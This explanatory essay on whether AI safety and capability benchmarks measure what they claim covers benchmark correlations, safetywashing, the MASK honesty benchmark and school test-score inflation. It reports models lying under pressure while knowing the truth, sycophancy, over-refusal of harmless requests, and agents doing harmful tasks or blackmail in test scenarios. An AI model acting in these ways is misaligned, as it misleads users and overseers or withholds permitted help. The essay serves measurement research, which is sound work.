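Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are tested. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations shrink when the people tested differ little on a trait, and that comparisons are especially misleading when this happens for some traits and not others. If nearly all the models in a sample refuse nearly every harmful request, a refusal benchmark will correlate weakly with other benchmarks, however good its questions are.

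### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai and colleagues apply this reasoning to published benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They ran 53 models, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 questions from each. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities and 39 test safety.

To decide which benchmarks should agree, the researchers noted what each benchmark's designers said it measured, then gave similar descriptions a common label. For example, they used the label "safety detection" for both a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and one described as a "content safety" dataset. They used categories from HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks, where these existed. This produced four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy.

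They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored hardly better than the median model. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on whether models followed the required answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words. Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

The researchers ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings. The average correlation was 0.29 higher between benchmarks with the same capability label than between those with the same safety label. Many pairs within refusal, safety detection and bias had correlations near or below zero.

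A ranking reduces each benchmark to one number per model, so the researchers also examined individual questions on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. They assumed that a model's chance of a correct answer depends on the model's level on some trait and the difficulty of the question:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(trait − difficulty)))

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single trait level per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate level for each. They held back 20 percent of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted which of those were correct. They scored each version by the chance that it gave a random correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a random wrong one. If separate levels hardly improve the predictions, one trait describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

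| Pairs of benchmarks | Average improvement from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

All the improvements are small, so the comparison between rows matters more than any single figure. Using separate traits for reasoning and knowledge benchmarks helps no more than using separate traits for two benchmarks of the same capability. In the rankings too, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label, except for summarization. A developer who reports gains on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark therefore has little basis for claiming two separate improvements.

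The category labels affect how much we can conclude from the safety results. "Unsafe behavior" combines a test of hazardous knowledge with a test of sycophancy, and there is no reason to expect those to agree. The refusal benchmarks have more similar aims, so their disagreement is more troubling. The researchers do not treat weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are poorly constructed, because a safety concept may have several dimensions.

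TruthfulQA was designed to measure whether a model answers truthfully, but it was grouped with the knowledge benchmarks because HELM had put it there. Separate traits improved predictions for pairs of knowledge benchmarks by only 0.002 on average. That average also includes pairs without TruthfulQA, but it gives little reason to think that the multiple-choice version used here measures much besides knowledge.

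Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, a problem that the 2024 paper *Safetywashing* had also found. However, the average difference in correlation was only 0.04.

Scores for refusal and over-refusal, where higher is better on both, correlated at −0.42, meaning that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones, so the trade-off may be weakening. The figure of 0.062 in the table is weaker evidence for two traits than it looks, because the formula cannot represent one trait that raises one score and lowers the other. The researchers reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks for this reason before fitting the formula, but they mention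 no reversal for over-refusal. A single readiness to refuse could therefore explain part of the result.

### Scoring format and mislabeled benchmarks

Desai and colleagues next asked whether a shared format makes benchmarks agree more than a shared concept does. They sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers graded by a model. They used a regression to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared format each added to the correlation between two benchmarks. A shared format added 0.275 and a shared concept 0.138. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a model or not, a shared format added 0.526 and a shared concept lowered the correlation by 0.058.

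This evidence is weaker than it looks, because format and concept overlap heavily in this set. Every benchmark graded by a model measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format, so a regression can't separate the effects of format and concept well. That one benchmark is multiple-choice, and it ranked models more like the other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks, as in the invented matrix. It correlated at 0.50 with a set of law school admission questions. The question-level analysis partly conflicts with this result, since separate traits predicted answers on those two benchmarks noticeably better than one trait did.

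The bias benchmarks offer a cleaner comparison, because several of them cover both race and gender. Correlations between the race and gender parts of one benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between different benchmarks of the same kind of bias. If the benchmarks measured racial bias and gender bias as distinct traits, two tests of gender bias should agree more than the race and gender parts of one benchmark. The researchers note that there may be no single trait of gender bias. In that case, a gain on one gender bias benchmark would support a claim about that benchmark only.

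They also tested whether particular benchmarks measure something other than what they are labeled as measuring. In BBQ, for example, a model might be told only that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may hold a stereotype, or it may simply reason badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation strength of 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ also has a bias score, but companies more often report accuracy. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy on BBQ was the only reported bias measure among those the researchers looked for. If training improves a model's reasoning, its BBQ accuracy may rise with no change in bias.

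Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, asks models to predict from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000, then penalizes differences between groups. Its scores tracked knowledge more closely than bias, and more knowledgeable models tended to score worse, perhaps because they know more about actual inequality and so predict larger differences. As a control, the researchers ran the same check on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and its scores clearly matched the over-refusal label better than any capability label they tried.

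These findings depend little on when the models were released or which model did the grading. Eight of the nine main results held separately for models released before and after October 2024. The ninth was in the same direction but was too uncertain to confirm in the smaller samples. All nine held when a different model regraded four of the benchmarks.

The more serious limits concern how to interpret the results. Psychologists can often compare a new test with an established one, but few if any AI benchmarks have been validated. The researchers therefore compared each benchmark with a whole group, but poor benchmarks can agree with each other without measuring the intended concept. Some useful measures also combine things that need not correlate. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up scores for five signs of health, and a baby can do well on one and badly on another. Finally,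 the analysis does not remove the effect of general ability, which may influence scores on many benchmarks. The researchers suggest that future work subtract the strongest common pattern from the scores before comparing concepts.

### What model size adds to a correlation

Kearns bases his objection to simple correlation checks on this last problem, which he traces to model size. He studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

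Kearns's structured capabilities model changes ordinary factor analysis in two ways. It lets the logarithm of a model's parameter count influence the latent factors, which represent capabilities, and it assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve from chance level to near 100 percent. As in ordinary factor analysis, each task has its own error term, so a badly worded task can affect its own score without distorting the estimate of a capability.

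In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. They roughly matched simple counting and parsing, tasks that require common sense or recognizing sarcasm, and tasks that require keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes from this contrast that the usual methods measure model size.

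His results make this conclusion doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term produced almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the size term added little to that. The version with size was still the better model by two standard measures that penalize complexity. It also predicted scores better than an existing method on 12 of 19 left-out tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

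The shape of the score scale can change how many traits an analysis finds. A linear analysis can treat tasks that differ only in difficulty as measuring different abilities, or merge distinct abilities because all of them improve in larger models. Parameter count is only a rough guide to general capability, since it explained 12 to 52 percent of the variation in scores on individual tasks. Kearns studied no safety benchmarks. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so his analysis cannot separate a capability from skill with that format.

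### Why a correlation needs a prediction

A more basic objection is that a correlation can't be judged until someone has said what it should be. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) builds on Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 idea that a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable things. A nomological network is a map of those relations. On this account, construct validity depends on whether measurements relate to one another as the map predicts.

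Freiesleben turns this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Specify which tasks make up the capability, and how it should relate to other capabilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task and check that its questions represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks of that task, and that it predicts any real outcome it is supposed to predict.
3. Combine the task scores and compare the correlations with the predictions.
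4. Where they conflict, revise the benchmarks or the map.

A map for truthfulness might predict a moderate positive correlation with knowledge, a negative one with sycophancy and almost none with refusal of harmful requests. A correlation of 0.9 with knowledge would then count against a truthfulness benchmark, even if the benchmark also correlated at 0.9 with every other truthfulness benchmark. The over-refusal results show why such predictions are useful. Over-refusal benchmarks were designed to catch excessive caution that refusal benchmarks reward, so a negative correlation between the two supports them. For most of the other safety concepts, Desai and colleagues had only a shared label, which isn't enough to predict how strongly two benchmarks should correlate.

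The weakness of the approach is the fourth step. If truthfulness scores correlate too strongly with knowledge, a developer can blame the benchmark or decide that truthfulness and knowledge are more closely related than expected. Freiesleben recommends suspecting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This helps only if the developer writes down the predictions before seeing the scores, because otherwise they can make almost any result fit.

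Freiesleben and Kearns disagree about how to map models' abilities. Freiesleben would start with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-supported account of how human mental abilities relate to one another, and revise it as evidence about models comes in. He argues that people will read words like "reasoning" in their human sense, so the technical meaning should stay close to that. Kearns objects that models, unlike humans, can memorize test questions from their training data and improve predictably with parameter count, and he prefers to build categories from models' scores. He also cites a 2024 attempt by Ilić and Gignac to sort leaderboard tasks by the human theory, which did not produce a statistical model with an acceptable fit. The choice is even harder for honesty or harmlessness, because the human theory covers only cognitive abilities.

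The psychologist Denny Borsboom rejects this approach because, in his view, a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in scores, which no amount of correlation can establish. Freiesleben replies that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and that fitting the predicted correlations is at least a necessary condition. This reply is reasonable for describing models, but a developer who says that training raised the scores by improving truthfulness is making the kind of causal claim Borsboom describes. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's proportionality test addresses that claim more directly because it uses the effects of an intervention.

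### Choosing benchmarks for confirmation

Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* describes the matrix as partly an attempt to give researchers a usable method, which the idea of a nomological network had lacked. A developer choosing held-out benchmarks can use the network to decide which properties to include and what results to expect, then use the matrix to see which benchmarks meet those expectations. Desai and colleagues released their models' answers and scores, so someone with a new benchmark only needs to run it on some of the same models and compare.

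Suppose the developer plans to train on the multiple-choice truthfulness benchmark in the invented matrix. The free-answer truthfulness benchmark is the best available confirmation because it is reliable, uses a different format, and correlates with the training benchmark far more strongly than tests of another property in another format do. Another multiple-choice truthfulness benchmark would probably correlate even more strongly, but part of that correlation would come from the shared format. Cronbach and Meehl similarly gave more weight to successful predictions about diverse behavior than to predictions about very similar behavior.

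The multiple-choice refusal benchmark is a poor measure of refusal but a useful check on format. If its score rises along with the truthfulness score after training unrelated to refusal, the model has probably become better at multiple choice. The developer should also add the missing knowledge exam.

These correlations can show that a benchmark is suitable for confirming a training result, but not that the training worked. If a developer chose the free-answer benchmark because it was a good measure of truthfulness, they can't dismiss it as a bad one when its score stays flat after training.

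## Separating the target property from general capability

Desai and colleagues did not control for general capability in their correlations. Controlling for it requires a capability score for each model and a way to compare models as if their scores were equal.

### Building a general capability score

Researchers usually measure general capability with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums. They make a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark, then rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. A model's value on this sum is its general capability score.

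If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation, all the weights are equal, and the first component captures this share of the total variance:

share = (1 + (number of benchmarks − 1) × correlation) / number of benchmarks

If every pair of 12 benchmarks correlates at 0.675, the first principal component captures 70 percent of the variance. A component with that share is therefore roughly an average of benchmarks that agree fairly well, but the share doesn't show why they agree. If all 12 are multiple-choice, the component score will include skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

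Capability scores are also imprecise. On the index published by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano scores 141, with a range of 136 to 146, and GPT-5.4 mini scores 149, with a range of 146 to 155. The ranges meet at 146, so an 8-point difference is barely enough to separate the models.

### Removing capability from a correlation

Suppose two safety benchmarks correlate at 0.70 across models, and each correlates at 0.80 with the capability score. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts each benchmark's scores from capability, then subtracts the predictions from the actual scores. The correlation between the two sets of leftovers is the partial correlation. It can also be calculated directly:

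partial correlation = (0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.80²)) = 0.06 / 0.36 = 0.17

If two benchmarks each correlate with general capability at 0.80 and share nothing else, they should correlate with each other at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Capability could therefore explain nearly all of the observed correlation of 0.70. Controlling for capability leaves a partial correlation of 0.17. With 30 unrelated models, its 95 percent interval runs from −0.21 to 0.50, so it isn't firm evidence that the benchmarks share a safety property.

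Even the partial correlation of 0.17 could come from noise in the capability score, because adjusting for a noisy score removes too little of capability's effect. If the score's reliability is 0.91, the corrected correlation between each benchmark and capability is 0.80 / √0.91, or 0.84. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.70 between the benchmarks, and the partial correlation would fall to about zero. The adjustment may also fail to remove the effect of a shared scoring format, so even a large partial correlation doesn't have to come from safety.

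### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared results on safety benchmarks with a score for general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They computed separate capability scores for 26 chat models and 27 base models, all with downloadable weights, from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first principal component captured 70.8 percent of the variance in benchmark results among the chat models and 78.3 percent among the base models.

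The researchers then correlated models' rankings on each safety benchmark with their rankings on capability, after reversing scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. They called correlations below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average among the chat models. The table gives some results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
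|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejects common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a grading model prefers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
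| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids selfish or harmful play in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy questions by Perez and colleagues | Doesn't side with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues considered about half of the safety benchmarks open to safetywashing because scores on them closely tracked capability. A developer could raise these scores by training a larger model, without using any new safety method.

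The correlations at the bottom of the table are "low" only in the sense that capability doesn't raise scores on those benchmarks. A correlation of −0.67 is still strong. If a new model is much more capable than the last one but no more sycophantic, that counts as progress, because the trend would predict more sycophancy.

A benchmark's correlation with general capability depends on its scoring rule as well as its questions. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers correlated with capability at 0.33, while the share that were both truthful and informative correlated at 0.73. Abstaining counts as truthful but not informative, and a weak model can abstain as easily as a strong one.

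Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, has the same problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model with 85 percent confidence in every answer and 95 percent accuracy has a Brier score of 0.0575. A model with 60 percent confidence in every answer and 60 percent accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.24. This happens because the Brier score in this example is the squared calibration error plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy), a term for uncertain outcomes. On one exam, good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while low calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

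The threshold of 0.40 is less precise than it looks. With 26 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.68. Eight of the 26 models here are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The ranking of benchmarks near the threshold could easily change with other models.

Later work supports the point about scoring rules and shows that such correlations can be unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In one of these benchmarks, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the two kinds of record had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, but the share of safe records labeled correctly had a correlation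 of only 0.16 with MMLU scores. That second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested.

Two safety benchmarks still agreed after adjusting for general capability. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and the other benchmark tests whether models answer forbidden questions under jailbreaks. With a score from two knowledge exams held constant, safety on the two correlated at 0.72 across 19 models (interval 0.17 to 0.97). This is convergent evidence for resistance to harmful requests, but not for safety in general, because AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only 0.13.

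### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A researcher can also build the separation into the benchmark. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for honesty, because a model can score higher on truthfulness tests by knowing more. A model is lying if it states a falsehood while knowing the truth, but if it believes the falsehood, it is inaccurate but honest.

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each has a factual proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The test has three steps:

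1. The model answers a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact. It might have to write a press statement that would sound better with a false figure.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the fact three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions. If the answers conflict, the researchers record that it has no belief.
3. A grading model works out which answer to the proposition each response implies. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is accurate if its belief matches the known answer.

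The researchers skip the neutral questions for examples where the prompt supplies the fact. When they labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time.

Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (correlation 0.87), while honesty scores tended to fall (−0.60). Models with fairly similar accuracy also lied at very different rates. Grok 2 held accurate beliefs in 73 percent of cases and lied in 63 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet held accurate beliefs in 82 percent and lied in 27 percent.

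The negative correlation partly reflects how honesty is scored. The score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief raise it. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lied in 15 percent of cases and the largest in 49 percent, but the smallest also made honest statements in only 16 percent. Counting only lies and honest statements, the share of lies rose from 49 to 68 percent, a much smaller increase. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation weakened when they left out cases with no belief, and disappeared when they also required a model to avoid lying in ten attempts at the same prompt. Their data therefore show that honesty did not improve with scale, but are weaker evidence that it got worse.

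A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #49*, a newsletter about the benchmark, objected to calling the results dishonesty, because more capable models may just be better at playing the role a prompt implies. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside the role, whether it had lied, its replies matched their verdicts in 83.6 percent of cases. This suggests that the model could recognize its statements as false, but it may still have made them to play the role. The distinction may not matter much to a user who receives a false statement, but it does matter for predicting how the model will behave without such a prompt.

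Newer results don't fit a simple trend. *Smarter Models Lie Less* compares MASK leaderboard scores with three capability tests and finds positive correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52, each based on 24 to 28 models. The interval for the smallest includes zero. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* adds seven newer models to the original data. Several are on or below the old downward trend, but two are among the most accurate and far more honest than the trend predicts.

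Training choices could explain this split. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training for honesty made the model lie less often. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses the 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning avoided lying 95 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from the same year. Keeping the examples private protects against memorized answers, but a developer can still train on similar situations.

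The leaderboard also allows a rough test of whether the same model becomes more honest when it reasons more. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 50, 49 and 47 percent at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so extra reasoning didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 72 to 82 percent with extended reasoning. Reasoning may help only if training has taught the model to use it for honesty, but two models are too few to establish that.

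### When capability makes a model safer

The main objection to controlling for capability is that capability may cause the good behavior. If a model gives fewer false medical answers because training taught it more medicine, subtracting the effect of capability would hide a real improvement.

The objection is right about whether the property improved when the property is defined by results, such as how often users receive false statements, but it does not apply when the property is a disposition, such as stating what one believes. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve properties such as truthfulness, but add that it also raises the risk of misuse, as the WMDP results suggest. A gain in one property therefore doesn't make a model safer overall.

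By comparing models of equal capability, a developer can test whether a method improved the property more than a gain in capability alone would have. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains two copies of one model, one on general textbooks and the other with a new truthfulness method, and measures each copy's capability in standard deviations across existing models.

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness benchmark |
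|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 50% |
| Trained on textbooks | 0.5 | 56% |
| Trained with the truthfulness method | 0.5 | 62% |

The new method raised the score by 12 points, so if the benchmark is sound, users would get 12 fewer false answers per 100 such questions. All 12 points are evidence that the model improved, but only the 6 beyond what ordinary training achieved at the same capability are evidence that the method adds something specific to truthfulness. If both copies had scored 62 percent, the model would still give more truthful answers than before, but training on textbooks would have worked just as well.

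Without the textbook-trained copy, the developer could estimate the expected gain from existing models. If their scores rise by 12 points for each standard deviation of capability, a model that improves by half a standard deviation would be expected to gain 6 points. This comparison is weaker because differences between models may not match changes within one model.

A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still be useful if researchers hold the starting model fixed. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model. But they doubt this practice will last, because developers are under pressure to improve popular scores by any means, including greater capability. They prefer benchmarks designed to separate the target property from capability.

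MASK provides a simple comparison at fixed capability. Adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama 2's honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. The instruction didn't change the models' weights, so new knowledge can't explain the gains, though more evasive answers could explain part of them.

Comparisons between developers also show that capability doesn't determine safety. Wang and colleagues adjusted safety rankings for capability and found that the developer's identity accounted for about 34 percent of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57 percent in resisting jailbreaks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) cites a study that used MASK's method and found different levels of honesty in models of similar size and accuracy. These results don't show which method made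 the difference, because developers differ in their data and training as well as their safety methods.

Comparing models with similar capability scores can mislead when those scores don't measure the relevant skill. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B score 47 and 50 percent on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, but their AgentHarm safety scores are 0.78 and 0.39. The older model may have refused more harmful tasks or failed at more of them, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe. The similar GPQA scores don't rule out the second explanation, because a science exam doesn't measure skill with software tools.

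Training can also distort the capability score. Suppose a truthfulness method teaches a model to say "I don't know" more often, and the capability tests count those answers as wrong. Measured capability falls even though the model knows as much as before. The developer would then compare the model with weaker ones and give the method too much credit.

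## Planning a before-and-after comparison

In the textbook example, a second copy of the model showed how much ordinary training would have raised the truthfulness score. The developer should plan for this copy, and settle the rest of the plan, before training starts, when nobody knows which scores will rise.

### State the predictions

The developer first writes down which scores should change and by how much. Suppose the developer in the invented case returns to the original model and tries a new truthfulness method, again using benchmark A to guide training. The plan might contain these predictions, all relative to a control model that gets the same amount of training on other material.

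| Role | Test | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized benchmark | A, multiple-choice questions on misconceptions | Up by at least 10 points |
| Held-out, same format | B, multiple-choice questions on health rumors | Up by at least 5 points |
| Held-out, different format | Written answers about misconceptions not in A | Up by at least 5 points |
| Capability control | Chemistry exam | Within 2 points |
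| Length control | Average number of words in written answers | Within 10 percent |
| Abstention control | Share of easy questions the model declines to answer | Within 2 points |
| Over-refusal control | Share of harmless requests the model refuses | Within 2 points |

The predictions for the held-out benchmarks are lenient because the developer rarely knows how much truthfulness counts toward each test's score, and some of the gain on A will probably be specific to A. The plan should also cover mixed results. For example, if B rises by 6 points but the written answers don't improve, the developer would claim a gain only on multiple-choice questions.

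*SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for models that sort and search library material, gives an example of a precise plan. The plan was to test whether the benchmark ranks models in the same order as two collections of real texts do, on four kinds of task. To pass, a task needed a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero, and at least three of the four tasks had to pass against both collections. *SHELF* fixed this rule before running three of the tasks, and disclosed that the correlations on the fourth, 0.877 and 0.777, were already known. Since those were well above the threshold, the claim depended on at least two of the other three tasks passing.

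A plan helps only if someone later compares it with the published results. *A Bayesian Selection Model for Correcting Outcome Reporting Bias* (2021) cites an investigation that did this for medical trials. Of 82 trials, 62 percent had major inconsistencies between the outcomes in the plan and those in the publication. Statistically significant results also had higher odds of being reported in full, by a factor of 2.4 for benefits and 4.7 for harms. The drawback of a fixed plan is that a surprising gain outside it counts only as a hypothesis for the next round of training.

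### Give each test a role

The optimized benchmark shows whether the training had any effect, and the held-out benchmarks show how far the effect extends. The controls check whether the model became more capable or more cautious, or changed the length of its answers. Length matters because a grading model may score long answers higher, while short answers have less room for errors.

Every extra test also adds a chance of a false alarm. If seven independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 30 percent. The developer can limit this risk by basing the claim on one held-out benchmark named in advance. The written test is the natural choice because it doesn't share A's format.

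Psychologists who study memory training distinguish near transfer, which is improvement on tasks much like the trained one, from far transfer, which is improvement on tasks that differ in content or form. People who practice memorizing strings of digits usually get better at similar memory tasks, but there is much weaker evidence that they get better at reasoning or schoolwork. In the plan above, a gain on B would be near transfer, and a gain on the written test would be somewhat farther transfer.

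A held-out test can also be too different from the training data to show whether a model learned from it. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents learn from business tasks, has 24 groups of tasks, each with five for training and five for testing. It spreads simple rules across the training tasks and recombines them in the test tasks. If the training tasks demonstrated the test procedure directly, an agent could improve by reusing a template. If the two sets were unrelated, a lack of improvement would not show that the agent can't learn, because it would have had nothing to transfer. *GDPevo* therefore specifies which scored points have a basis in the training tasks and what changes at test time. A developer can do the same for truthfulness by listing which misconceptions, subjects and formats the training covers.

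### Evidence from schools

Education researchers have studied narrow gains for decades, because schools often face rewards or public pressure over a single test. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, examined a large, poor urban district in the United States that published its schools' results. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

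| Mathematics test | Year | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, last year of official use | 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, first year | 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, given by the researchers | 1990 | 3.83 |

The scores are grade equivalents, so 3.7 is the level of an average pupil in the seventh month of third grade. When the district changed tests, scores fell by about half a school year and then recovered. Meanwhile, schools' scores on the old test had fallen by four months. The old test also had easier norms because its publisher had set them seven years earlier. On comparable norms, the median school in 1990 scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

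Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the new test, with the same design but different questions, a few weeks after the official one. The results were within one month of the official scores. Low effort therefore probably explains little of the gap, although practice on the first test could have hidden some of the effect of low effort.

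The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as the new official test but included open-ended questions. Such questions are harder in themselves, so the researchers first calibrated their test in two districts where the official test didn't carry high stakes. Pupils in the studied district then scored seven months lower on it than on the official test in mathematics, and three months lower in reading. A developer can calibrate a written benchmark similarly by running it on models that nobody trained on A.

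Reading scores fit the explanation less neatly. The median school's reading score on the new test hardly recovered after 1987, and in 1990 the median school did about as well on the old test as on the new one. A small gap is to be expected when there was little gain to inflate. But the reading comparisons don't all agree, so the mathematics results are better evidence. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the study identifies neither the district nor the tests. The researchers withheld the names because they had promised the district confidentiality, but outsiders still can't check the tests.

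Kentucky promised teachers money for better results on its state test (Education Week, 1998). *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers there credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. The survey collected teachers' opinions and did not measure learning, but the teachers had little reason to play down how much their pupils had learned.

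Across the country, the average discrepancy is smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates from data for 2009 to 2024 that gains on state tests exceeded gains on a lower-stakes national test by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. It lists teaching to the test and real progress on material that only the state test covers as possible causes. *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains* (Koretz and Hamilton, 2003) warns that even meaningful gains transfer incompletely, because different tests support different conclusions. It considers comparing trends on two tests useful only when the disparity is very large. As a more sensitive alternative, it suggests finding out which parts of performance improved and comparing those with what people want to conclude.

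Who writes the test also affects the size of the measured effect. *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) reviewed 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programs and found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. According to the education site EdCentral, a later review by Wolf and Harbatkin covered 373 studies and 1,553 effects. Within the same study, effects were 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations larger on tests made by people with a stake in the program.

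In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) used answers to individual questions from 32 randomized trials to investigate why effects are larger on researchers' own tests than on independent ones. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations on independent tests and 0.14 higher on researchers' own. Effects also varied more from question to question on the researchers' tests. On one vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 standard deviations, but the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3, even though the program reportedly hadn't taught that word directly. Adjusting for this variation between questions reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12, so most of it remains unexplained.

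A test made by a teaching program's developers can be useful because it may cover what the program taught, while an independent test may leave much of it out. A model developer can therefore reasonably use an in-house benchmark to guide training, but gains on it are only weak confirmation that the trained property changed. Reporting gains by group of questions would also show whether a few questions produced most of the improvement.

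Before-and-after comparisons are easier to control with models than with pupils, because a developer can train two identical copies of a model differently, and a model doesn't learn from taking a test unless someone trains it on that test. But a model can practice on hundreds of thousands of similar questions, far more than a pupil could, so it may learn a format much more thoroughly. The school figures show that narrow gains happen, but we can't use them to predict how large such gains will be in models.

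### Hide the held-out tests

If the people choosing the data and method can see the held-out scores, they will tend to keep whatever raises those scores, and picking the best of many methods biases the result. A separate team can instead keep the tests, search the training data for close copies of the questions, and run the tests once after the developer has settled on the final version.

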